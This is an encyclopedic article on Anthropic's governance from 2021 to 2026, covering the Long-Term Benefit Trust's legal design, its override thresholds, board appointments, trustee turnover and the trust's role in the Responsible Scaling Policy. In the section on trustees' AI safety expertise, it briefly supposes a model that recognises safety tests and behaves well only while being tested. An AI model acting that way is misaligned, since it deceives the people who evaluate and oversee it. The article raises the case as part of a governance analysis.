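# Anthropic's board, leadership and Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021 to 2026

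## How the Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed, and who can change it

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence models, was founded in 2021 by seven people, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, has the right to fill a majority of the seats on its board of directors. In most companies of this kind, the founders and investors choose the board. Anthropic kept this arrangement with the trust when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. People who have studied the trust disagree about how much power it has over the company. Part of the disagreement is about what the founding documents let the trustees do and who can rewrite those documents without the trustees.

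### Boards and public benefit corporations

A board of directors oversees a company. It chooses and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the managers and staff. Normally the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, and only stockholders can sue directors for failing in their duties. Directors also often receive part of their pay in stock. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it observed that all the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. It left aside the old legal debate over whether directors may ever put customers or the public ahead of stockholders.

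Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors weigh stockholders' returns against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against a public benefit purpose. This purpose is set out in the certificate of incorporation, the charter that the company files with the state. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once. Willison (2026) reviewed the filed versions and found that the 2021 certificate referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later ones refer to its long-term benefit.

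Anthropic's corporate form lets directors balance these interests but does little to make them do so. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "permits" its directors to balance them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offers its shares to the public, describes the company as "required to balance" them. The change in wording makes less difference to people outside the company than it seems to, because the public does not elect directors and cannot take them to court to enforce the duty. A director who gave the public's interests almost no weight would answer to the stockholders, who might have no reason to complain.

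### Why Anthropic added a trust

Anthropic's case for going further rests on externalities, the costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it, such as pollution or the wider value of education. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but most of the general public has no contract with it and so cannot. Anthropic argues that ordinary corporate governance serves these people worse as a company's externalities grow. It expects AI to have externalities of unprecedented size, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as very large benefits to health and safety. Laws and social norms restrain other industries with large externalities, but in Anthropic's view they have not caught up with AI. The company therefore set out to change its own directors' incentives.

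Anthropic also wrote that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, since revenue pays for the frontier models its safety research depends on. The trust was meant for extreme events, and Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trust's directors could make sure executives had reason to check a future model for catastrophic risks before racing to release it first. This makes the trust hard to judge from outside, because years without a visible clash between trustees and company would be equally consistent with a trust that works as intended and a powerless one. The externalities argument also explains only why directors who answer to stockholders alone may neglect the public. Whether five people first selected by the company will do better depends on the details of the design.

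The investment documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, the Series A of 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for suitable members and had lawyers "red-team" the structure, or search for ways to break it. When its Series C round closed in 2023, the company amended its certificate of incorporation to give the committee's role to the trust. The amendment also created a board seat for Series C and later investors. Anthropic announced the trust publicly that September. It called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

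### How the trust works

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest account of how the Trust works. The three lawyers helped build the Trust and served as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their description is informed and also friendly.

The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of stock that Anthropic created in 2023 and that only the trust holds. Class T stock lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors, but gives it no vote on the other matters that go to stockholders generally. The stock carried a very small financial claim in 2023 and, according to the 2026 registration statement, now carries none. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a reverse split on September 17, 2026 turned the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. The trust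 can still elect the same number of directors, because that right belongs to the class and doesn't depend on the number of shares.

A "purpose trust", an unusual type of trust that Delaware law allows, holds this stock. Its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose, without the beneficiaries that most trusts have, such as the children for whom a trustee manages a family's money, who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves. The trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own, and trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of those it affects. Because their mandate includes profit, they could not properly act as if only safety mattered. Besides the five voting trustees, the trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow job is to keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law.

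Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. Each serves a one-year term, so that the others regularly reconsider the appointment. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues describe this as a duty to listen that gives the company no veto. But it does give the people the trust is supposed to hold to account a regular say in who joins it.

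A separate agreement with the company also entitles trustees to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

Finally, the certificate entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. One is a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the company's voting power, for which the 2024 text required five calendar days' notice. Another is the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops. A right to notice is weaker than a veto, and neither the lawyers' account nor the post by loops mentions a direct power to block decisions. The Wall Street Journal's Theo Francis,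 however, wrote that the trust can block important decisions, in an article that the Swiss magazine Bilanz carried in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). As loops interprets the arrangement, a trust that objects to a planned action has to act through the directors it has elected.

The number of those directors was to rise in steps, from one of five to two and then to three, a majority. Anthropic gave two reasons for going slowly: it wanted room to correct an experimental structure, and it thought that young companies run best with few parties to satisfy. The certificate set the last step, the "Final Phase-In Date", at the earlier of May 24, 2027 and eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. The company met the funding condition first. The trust gained the right to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third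 in November 2024, which implies that the board made its determination in about March of that year. The trust was slow to fill its seats. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust.

### The routes to amendment

The trust's designers had to make it hard to undo but still possible to repair. Morley and colleagues describe a "single, harmonized set of processes" for any amendment that could materially alter the trust or its rights. They say these processes apply across the certificate, the trust agreement (the separate contract that governs the trust) and the other key agreements between the trust and Anthropic.

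Under these processes, the trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. The lawyers give no reason for that cutoff, but it was probably meant to stop the trustees and directors they had chosen from rewriting the trust without the stockholders. If the cutoff followed the certificate's timetable, the trustees and the board lost this option in November 2024.

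Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers even if the trustees object. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe". The required supermajority grows as the trust's power phases in, on the theory that by then the company will have more experience with the structure and less need to adjust it, and the stakes will be higher.

Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that compared Anthropic's structure with that of OpenAI, where a mission-driven body also controls a public benefit corporation. The paper rated Anthropic's the better model, citing the power of a supermajority of its investors to terminate the arrangement. Trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters, so somebody should be able to stop them if they go badly wrong. But investors could also use this power against trustees who are doing their job. How easily they could do so depends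 on the size of the supermajority, and in 2023 neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave a number.

### The argument that the trust may be powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, wrote about that omission in 2024. He argued that everything then public was consistent with a trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked. Trustees who knew about the override might hold back even if nobody used it. He objected to the secrecy and thought Anthropic would have published the terms if they had looked good. He did not claim that the trustees should be free from all outside control.

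He then ordered the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. Stein-Perlman (2024) reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that an amendment modifying the trust had to reach a "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could meet it with either a large share of all votes counted together or a set share of each of three groups counted separately. The table below refers to preferred stock, which is the kind venture investors usually hold.

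| Stock that must approve | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Counted together:** all voting stock | at least 75% | at least 85% |
| **Or group by group:** founders' voting common stock | a majority | at least 75% |
| and Series A preferred stock | a majority | at least 50% |
| and all other voting preferred stock | a majority | at least 75% |

These figures exclude Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock. The change date is the first anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date.

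The rules in the left-hand column fit poorly with Anthropic's public description. The company had written of "sufficiently large supermajorities", but until November 2025 three simple majorities were enough, as long as one came from the founders' stock. Stein-Perlman called the threshold for that period "pretty low" and said the description was odd and misleading if it referred to this clause. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have meant the trust agreement instead.

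The percentages apply to all outstanding voting stock, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If a company had 1 billion votes outstanding, the amendment would need 750 million at the 75% threshold, and holders of slightly more than 250 million could block it. At 85%, it would need 850 million, and holders of slightly more than 150 million could block it. Non-voting stock is not counted, so if the company also had 500 million non-voting shares, the holders who blocked the amendment at 85% would own only about a tenth of the company.

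That holdout still has to worry about the group-by-group vote, where the founders matter most. Lichtenberg reports that the seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each. If their holdings were also equal under the older certificate, a majority of founder stock meant four founders, so four had to refuse to block the vote. The 75% requirement raised the number who must agree to six, so any two founders could block it. Two founders could not have blocked the 85% vote alone, because they hold less than 3% of the company. All seven hold roughly a tenth of it, and together they would have more than 15% of the votes only if about a third or more of the company's stock were non-voting. The trust was therefore fairly safe from outside investors acting against the founders' wishes, but much less safe if founders and investors agreed with each other.

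Amazon and Google, both very large investors, turned out to hold non-voting stock. Before that was known, critics had also worried that the two companies might supply much of a supermajority by themselves.

The certificate also required at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five, to approve changes to the Class T provisions. Once the trust had filled its three seats, such a change would have needed votes from at least two directors it had chosen. Stein-Perlman thought this protected the trust well against changes to the certificate, but as far as he could tell it did nothing to protect the trust agreement, which he had not seen.

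Stein-Perlman was also suspicious of how the trust could be enforced. The lawyers had written that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, could "enforce" the trust, which sounded to him like a simple way to subvert it. He later reported, in a comment beneath his post, that someone independent of Anthropic had told him the provision is normal in Delaware law and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. He had not verified this, but the lawyers' account supports it, since they cite the Delaware statute on purpose trusts as the source of the right. A trust with no beneficiaries has nobody who would naturally take its trustees to court, so its founding document can name someone. On that reading, enforcing the trust means asking a court to hold trustees to its terms, and stockholders have no general right to direct them. Some doubt remains because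 the terms include concern for profit. Another commenter asked whether trustees might have an affirmative duty to see that the company makes money, and the answer depends on the wording of the trust agreement. The lawyers mention no right of enforcement for the public.

After trying to work out who owned which shares, Stein-Perlman also tentatively concluded that the threshold was "super reasonable". He kept asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement or let a trusted outsider read it.

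### What changed by October 2026

The March 2025 version of the certificate had the same thresholds, which change over time. Without an amendment, an override in 2026 would have required 85% of the voting stock or the three separate approvals. In September 2026, Anthropic amended the certificate ahead of its listing. loops read the new text and found no provision letting other stockholders override the trust. One clause allows Class T stock to become ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement.

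Anthropic may not have removed an override in September, because the older certificate may never have contained one. In a 2024 footnote, Stein-Perlman noted that Class T stock seemed to last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower its holder while it lasted. He thought this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside. If it was right, the certificate never let stockholders act without the trustees, and the 85% requirement applied in addition to the trustees' consent. The board's 75% vote also supports this reading, because a failsafe against the trust would be weak if it needed the approval of directors the trust had elected. However, the lawyers' statement that the certificate and the trust agreement share the same amendment processes, including the one that bypasses the trustees, is evidence against it. Stein-Perlman warned that he lacked the background to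 spot a well-hidden loophole, and the documents are hard even for people who have that background.

The 85% figure comes from the older certificate and can't be relied on to describe the trust agreement. The claim that stockholders can act without the trustees comes from Anthropic's announcement and from its lawyers, who gave no percentage. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz still described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed. Another unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, may also bind the trust, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

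Anthropic filed its registration statement four days later, along with new classes of stock and new voting rights for the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

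## The directors, from five seats to seven

The trust's influence depends on how many of its board seats it has filled and with whom. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, the board had five seats and four directors: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Luke Muehlhauser and Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen none of them. By April 2026 the board had seven directors, and Anthropic said the trust had appointed a majority. One of the trust's appointees left the next month, and the board went back to an even split between trust appointees and other directors.

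### The first four directors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold the common stockholders' two seats, according to loops, who read the September 2026 certificate. Anthropic disclosed in its registration statement that Daniela Amodei also chairs the board.

Razavi, from the venture capital firm Spark Capital, holds the investors' seat and is elected by holders of voting preferred stock. Under earlier versions of the certificate, loops notes, certain decisions needed either the approval of the investors' director or the votes of 61% of all directors. If the trust had filled all three of its seats on a five-member board, its directors would have had 60% of the votes, so they would have needed Razavi's approval or a fourth vote. On a board of seven, four directors make 57%, so they would have needed a fifth. An unpublished contract with investors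 listed these decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether dismissing the chief executive was one of them.

The September 2026 certificate no longer contains the 61% rule. Razavi's approval still matters when the company issues certain kinds of stock, such as stock for a new employee option plan. The board can issue this stock without her approval, but that triggers anti-dilution provisions, which protect existing investors against a shrinking share of the company. loops thinks the unpublished contract probably gives her other powers.

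Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that funds research on AI safety. He was a director by 2023 and probably joined well before that, since Daniela Amodei thanked him when he left for helping Anthropic through its "first phase of growth". It is less clear who chose him. The only clue is a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), in which the commenter had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy could fill the seat until the trust took it over.

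He left in May 2024. Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. The same commenter believed this and saw nothing suspicious in the departure, but guessed that Open Philanthropy also wanted some distance from Anthropic. The commenter thought that simply giving up a board seat was a bad idea.

### The later appointments

Anthropic announced Muehlhauser's departure together with the appointment of Jay Kreps, the first director it publicly said the trust had chosen. Kreps was the co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data infrastructure company. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* gives mostly commercial reasons for the choice. The company wanted his experience of building and scaling technology companies, and expected his knowledge of data infrastructure and open-source software to help it make products for business customers. Neil Buddy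 Shah, who chairs the trust, added that Kreps would guide Anthropic through its growth while upholding its commitment to safe AI.

Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined in May 2025, bringing the number of directors to five. Anthropic again named the trust as the appointing body.

Chris Liddell joined the board next, on February 13, 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Daniela Amodei explained the choice by his record in technology, public service and governance, and by the judgment Anthropic needed as AI's effect on society grew. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) also mentions his key role in taking General Motors public. Anthropic confidentially filed for its own listing four months later, so this experience was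 probably part of his appeal, though the company did not mention it. Anthropic did not disclose who had appointed him, writing only that stockholders and the trust elect the board.

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. He had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and early in his career he worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programs. Daniela Amodei compared getting medicines to people safely and at scale with what Anthropic tries to do with AI. Shah said Narasimhan had spent his career handling breakthrough science responsibly.

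All four men had run large companies or managed their finances, and none had made a career in AI safety. Critics had already raised this concern in 2024, when Kreps was the only one of the four on the board. Stein-Perlman called it "maybe quite concerning" that the trust had lost its two AI safety experts and was putting people from outside the field on the board. Another commenter in the same discussion regretted that nobody focused on safety had replaced Muehlhauser.

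The objection has some force, because a director who can't judge the technical evidence about a model's risks has to rely on the staff. However, the trust's mandate covers the company's commercial health as well as its mission. Narasimhan's industry, pharmaceuticals, also has long experience of holding back profitable products until tests show they are safe, which may make his background more relevant to the job than it first appears.

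### Did the trust fill its seats late?

The table lists each appointment alongside the date on which the trust gained the right to fill that seat. The first of these dates is the one projected in the 2021 investment documents.

| Seat | Right to fill it | Appointment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of five | 2023 | Kreps, May 2024 | About five months after the end of 2023 |
| Second of five | July 2024 | Hastings, May 2025 | About ten months |
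| Third of five | November 2024 | Liddell, February 2026 (by inference) | About 15 months |
| Fourth of seven | By April 2026 | Narasimhan, April 2026 | Unknown |

For a while nobody outside Anthropic could check whether it was keeping to a timetable. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that the trust controlled one of five seats and would get a majority "at an unspecified future date". In his 2024 post, Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to state whether and when the trust had elected anyone. Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment shortly afterwards.

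One commenter on the post thought it about 75% likely that the appointment was late and that Anthropic announced it then to head off bad publicity, but suspected that the appointment itself had been in preparation for some time. A reply attributed the timing to coincidence or to questions inside the company. Neither commenter had direct evidence. The first made a better point about the board's size. Anthropic had talked about the trust adding a fifth director, but the board still had four because Muehlhauser left as Kreps arrived.

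Soon afterward, a press report gave the dates for the second and third seats. Stein-Perlman found this encouraging and stopped asking for the milestones behind them. He thought it explained why nobody had replaced Muehlhauser, since the trust would soon control another seat. But the trust did not fill a second seat in July 2024 or in November.

Anthropic did not explain the timing when it announced Kreps, Liddell or Narasimhan. Its published reasons for phasing in the trust's rights do not explain why the trust left those rights unused for 10 or 15 months. The trust had two vacancies in mid-2024, and the three remaining trustees may have had trouble recruiting directors while also looking for new trustees. Finding a well-known executive with the time and no conflicting interests can also take many months.

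The trust lost some influence because of the delay. It could have chosen a majority of the board from November 2024, but for the next six months Kreps was the only director it had publicly appointed.

### Who appointed Liddell?

The 15-month gap in the table rests on the assumption that the trust appointed Liddell. The evidence for this starts with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that, with Narasimhan's arrival, "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". A majority of seven is at least four. Anthropic had publicly credited the trust with appointing only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, so it must have been counting at least one other director.

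loops concluded that the fourth was Liddell, by a process of elimination. The September 2026 certificate gives two seats to the common stockholders, one to the holders of voting preferred stock and four to the trust. If the Amodeis occupy the common seats and Razavi the preferred one, everybody else must come from the trust. The weak point is the "if". The certificate assigns seats to kinds of stock and does not name the people in them.

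Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, at first drew the same conclusion in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post. He later decided that Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei, and credited Stein-Perlman with the correction. On this account, she originally held a seat that belonged to the common stockholders. In November 2024 control of that seat passed to the trust, and the trust never replaced her.

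The older seat numbers lend this some support. From November 2024 the trust had the right to fill three of the five seats, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the other two to the preferred and the common stockholders, one each. A year later, an organization chart by Pasricha, in *Anthropic*, listed five directors: the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. Razavi represented the preferred stock, and the two Amodeis could not both hold the common stockholders' single seat. Unless Anthropic had already enlarged the board, one of them held a seat that the trust could have given to someone else. In that case the trust's third seat was never empty, because the trustees had left a co-founder in it.

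This does not settle whom Anthropic was counting in April 2026, because the board had grown in the meantime. The word "now" helps a little. There are three possibilities:

- If the trust's appointees included Liddell but not Daniela Amodei, they were three of six in February and four of seven in April. Narasimhan's arrival created the majority, as Anthropic's wording implies.
- If they included Daniela Amodei but not Liddell, they had already been three of five in 2025. They slipped to three of six when Liddell joined and regained the majority in April.
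- If they included both, they were already four of six in February, and Narasimhan changed nothing.

Anthropic's wording fits the first possibility best, and loops's reading of the later certificate agrees with it. Most likely, Daniela Amodei sat in a seat under the trust's control during 2025, then moved to a second common seat when the company enlarged the board, and the trust appointed Liddell to one of the seats this opened up. One more sentence in Anthropic's February announcement would have settled the question. The answer matters because a majority that included Daniela Amodei would have depended on the company's president, one of the executives the board is supposed to oversee.

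### Kreps's departure and the tie-break

The majority on the seven-member board lasted about five weeks. On May 22, 2026, Kreps announced on LinkedIn that he had stepped down after two years. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest, but doesn't attribute that reason to Kreps. In June, Anthropic's company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, listed the six remaining directors: the Amodeis, Razavi, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

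The trust had picked three of these six directors, whether or not Liddell was one of them. If the third was Daniela Amodei instead, the trust had picked only two from outside the company.

The trust kept its majority on paper. Anthropic's registration statement describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a phrase that refers to the number of seats. The trust's four seats out of seven count toward that majority even if some are vacant, but only sitting directors can vote.

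The company's descriptions of the trust added to the confusion. Kingston found it strange that Anthropic still linked to a page that described the trust's majority as yet to come, months after announcing that the trust had one. Kahn (2026) likewise wrote in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* on October 21 that the trust could elect a growing share of a seven-person board and "eventually a majority".

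An empty seat matters more at Anthropic than at many companies because the certificate has a tie-break rule. If the directors split evenly, the chief executive decides, as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. loops points out that the vacancy makes such ties possible.

Suppose the trust's three directors wanted to delay the release of a new model, and the Amodeis and Razavi wanted to go ahead. If a fourth trust appointee filled the seventh seat and also favored delay, the trust's directors would win four to three. With six directors, the vote is tied and Dario Amodei decides. A tied motion normally fails, so without the tie-break rule neither side could pass a motion. With the rule, the chief executive's side can pass motions that all three of the trust's directors oppose, while the trust's directors need at least one vote from the other side.

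Dario Amodei could not use the rule to break a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest. But a tie would not remove him, because a motion to dismiss him would need a majority, which is more than three of the six votes.

This arithmetic assumes that directors vote with whoever put them on the board, but they are free not to. Razavi might side with the trust's directors on a safety question, and Hastings or Narasimhan might agree with management. The arithmetic matters in the rare case of a deep split between the trust's directors and the founders, which is the kind of case Anthropic created the trust for.

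The trust could have ended this situation, because the empty seat was its to fill. In early October, loops urged it to "really get on filling that vacant seat". The trust was short of trustees at the time, as it had been in 2024. Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26 and began presenting its shares to investors on November 10. Its *Announcements* page shows no new director between those dates, so it went to investors with six directors and a seat that had been empty for more than five months.

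## Trustees and executives who joined and left

The trust was also short of trustees when it left a board seat empty in 2026. As of that autumn, it had not had its full five since December 2023. Nine people had served as trustees by October 2026, and five of them had left, including one who went to work for Anthropic.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organization | 2023 | |
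| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development nonprofit | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism organization | 2023 | January 2026 |
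| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard University | October 2026 | |

### How the first trustees left

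Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company's board chose the first five trustees. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, from May 2024, says its executives chose them, and that they wanted expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. The difference may be small, since the chief executive and the president were also directors. One of the five, Paul Christiano, had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, the rival company that Anthropic's founders left.

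Matheny and Christiano both left within a year. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Matheny wanted to preempt potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left to head AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body. He told TIME he had resigned before taking the job.

Anthropic said the remaining trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The first replacement, Fontaine, joined about 14 months after Christiano left. In those 14 months, three trustees held all of the trust's powers, including the right to choose a majority of the board from November 2024.

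Bahl and Robinson stayed until January 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues must have re-elected them. Anthropic (2026) announced that they had "concluded their terms" and did not explain why. Both praised the company's leaders as they left. Robinson, by then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said he was impressed that their commitment to safety had lasted as the company grew. This praise is only weak evidence that there was no dispute, because people rarely criticize a company in its own announcement of their departure. Shah is the only one of the first five trustees who remains.

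### The new trustees

Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic attributed the appointment to the growing effect of advanced AI on national security. Dario Amodei added that he had long believed democracies needed to keep the lead in responsible AI development. Fontaine mentioned conversations with both Amodeis and the trust, which gives some idea of how the trustees carry out their duty to consult the company.

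Cuéllar had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California and had served in three presidential administrations. He had also co-led California's policy working group on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Shah said the trust needed people who understood AI's role in competition between countries.

On July 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, through the global financial crisis, and shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for research on banks and financial crises. Anthropic expects him to contribute to its economic research and to the trust's other work.

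Stubbs followed in October. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and was later Harvard's dean of science. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the U.S. government on defense and technology. Kahn reports that Stubbs uses AI in his research every day and has written that scientific results are hard to reproduce when a model can give different answers to the same question.

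These appointments did little to increase the trust's size. Cuéllar arrived as Bahl and Robinson left, which took the trust from four members to three. Bernanke brought it back to four in July, Cuéllar's exit in August reduced it to three, and Stubbs made it four again. The trust had three or four members for most of its existence, although Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, described it in August as down to three from "its usual five".

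### Has the trust lost its AI safety expertise?

Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership mostly fits this description. Christiano was the only trustee whose career was in technical AI safety research, and the trust has had no one with that background since April 2024. The one trustee from an organization devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, left in January 2026.

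The trust only partly exchanged AI safety and effective altruism for national security, law and economics. National security was one of the three fields in which Anthropic wanted expertise from the start, and Matheny provided it. Two of the first five trustees ran global health and development organizations, and one of them, Shah, still chairs the trust. Cuéllar, the only trustee from law, left after seven months. By late October, the trust had one trustee each from global health, national security, economics and physics.

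Anthropic's registration statement, its most formal account of the trust, lists AI safety first among the fields in which it intends trustees to have expertise. When the company announced Bernanke's appointment, it listed the trustees' collective experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. The second list, which omits AI safety, was the more accurate description of the trustees.

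There are good reasons for the change. The trust mainly chooses directors, and a judge or a former central banker probably knows more than a safety researcher about how boards behave under pressure. Some of the harms that worried Anthropic, such as economic disruption, are outside technical AI safety. The company also employs safety researchers who can brief the trustees, including Jan Leike, who joined in May 2024 after leaving OpenAI and complaining that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Someone with Bernanke's reputation also has little to lose by disagreeing with Anthropic.

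The main argument against the change is that the trust was meant for extreme events, and in many of those the trustees would have to judge technical evidence. Suppose Anthropic's staff concluded that a new model was very unlikely to sabotage the company's research. A trustee without training in AI research could ask sensible questions about how they reached that conclusion, but might not notice that the model could have recognized the tests and behaved well only during them. Trustees who rely on Anthropic's researchers for this knowledge depend on the people whose work they are supposed to check. Stubbs may help, since he has spent decades judging difficult data, but he comes from another field.

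A less obvious concern is that the newer trustees' expertise is also useful to Anthropic as a business. A company that sells AI to governments and worries about regulation would welcome advice from a foreign policy expert, a former judge and a former central bank head. Shah said Cuéllar would help Anthropic "navigate" a world in which governments were rapidly adopting AI. Such advice may also serve the mission, but giving it is closer to consulting than to oversight.

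### What trustees do between elections

Trustees advise the board and executives, especially on AI's risks and effects on society. Weinberg and Pau report, citing a person familiar with the matter, that trustees often attend board meetings, advise on policy and safety, and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Anthropic says it pays them only for their time and service and gives them no share of profits. Pay that high could still make a trustee reluctant to lose the position, although the other trustees, not the company, decide who gets another term.

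The trust has a more formal role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the first version, from September 2023, any change needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. The board could approve a change even if the trustees objected.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect in February 2026, strengthened the trust's role. The policy now requires Anthropic to publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that both the board and the trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on "marginal risk".

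Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what already exists. If a new Claude model could give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack, but a rival's model already offered nearly as much, releasing Claude would carry little marginal risk even though the absolute risk was high. A company could use this argument to justify releasing almost anything as long as its competitors were equally careless, so it makes sense to require the trustees' approval as well. If they refused, Anthropic could not proceed on that basis without breaking its own policy. This is the closest thing to a veto in the trust's published role, but it covers only decisions that rely on this argument, and Anthropic's staff write the reports.

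Anthropic expanded the trust's role on April 29, 2026, in version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic (2026), the new version requires regular briefings for the trust, lets it request outside review of risk reports and gives it the power to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The approval power could matter a great deal, because Anthropic could otherwise choose lenient reviewers. GovAI notes that version 3.0 required outside review when a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had removed a significant amount of material from the published report. The public sees the least in those cases, but the trustees can reject a reviewer they don't trust.

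Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, a model would count as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also treat this threshold as met if it saw or expected AI progress at double the earlier rate, probably because AI was doing much of the research. Trustees would then be choosing reviewers for some of the hardest technical questions in the field, which strengthens the case for having a safety specialist among the trustees.

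These powers have a weaker basis than the trust's right to elect directors, which is written into the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework", and the company revised it five times between February and July 2026. The board could try to remove the trust's approval rights in another revision. The trust's best protection would be to fill its four board seats with people who would vote against such a change.

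Trustees have also begun to comment publicly on the company. Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress toward its mission, ends with a commentary from the trust.

None of Anthropic's announcements about its trustees and directors describes the trust removing a director or opposing management. Kreps, the only publicly confirmed trust appointee to leave the board, announced his own resignation. The trustees may still have disagreed with management, since they would have no need to publicize changing an executive's mind in a private meeting.

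### The executives

Anthropic's board chooses the chief executive, and management hires the other executives. Trustees can influence these choices only through their advice or the directors they elect.

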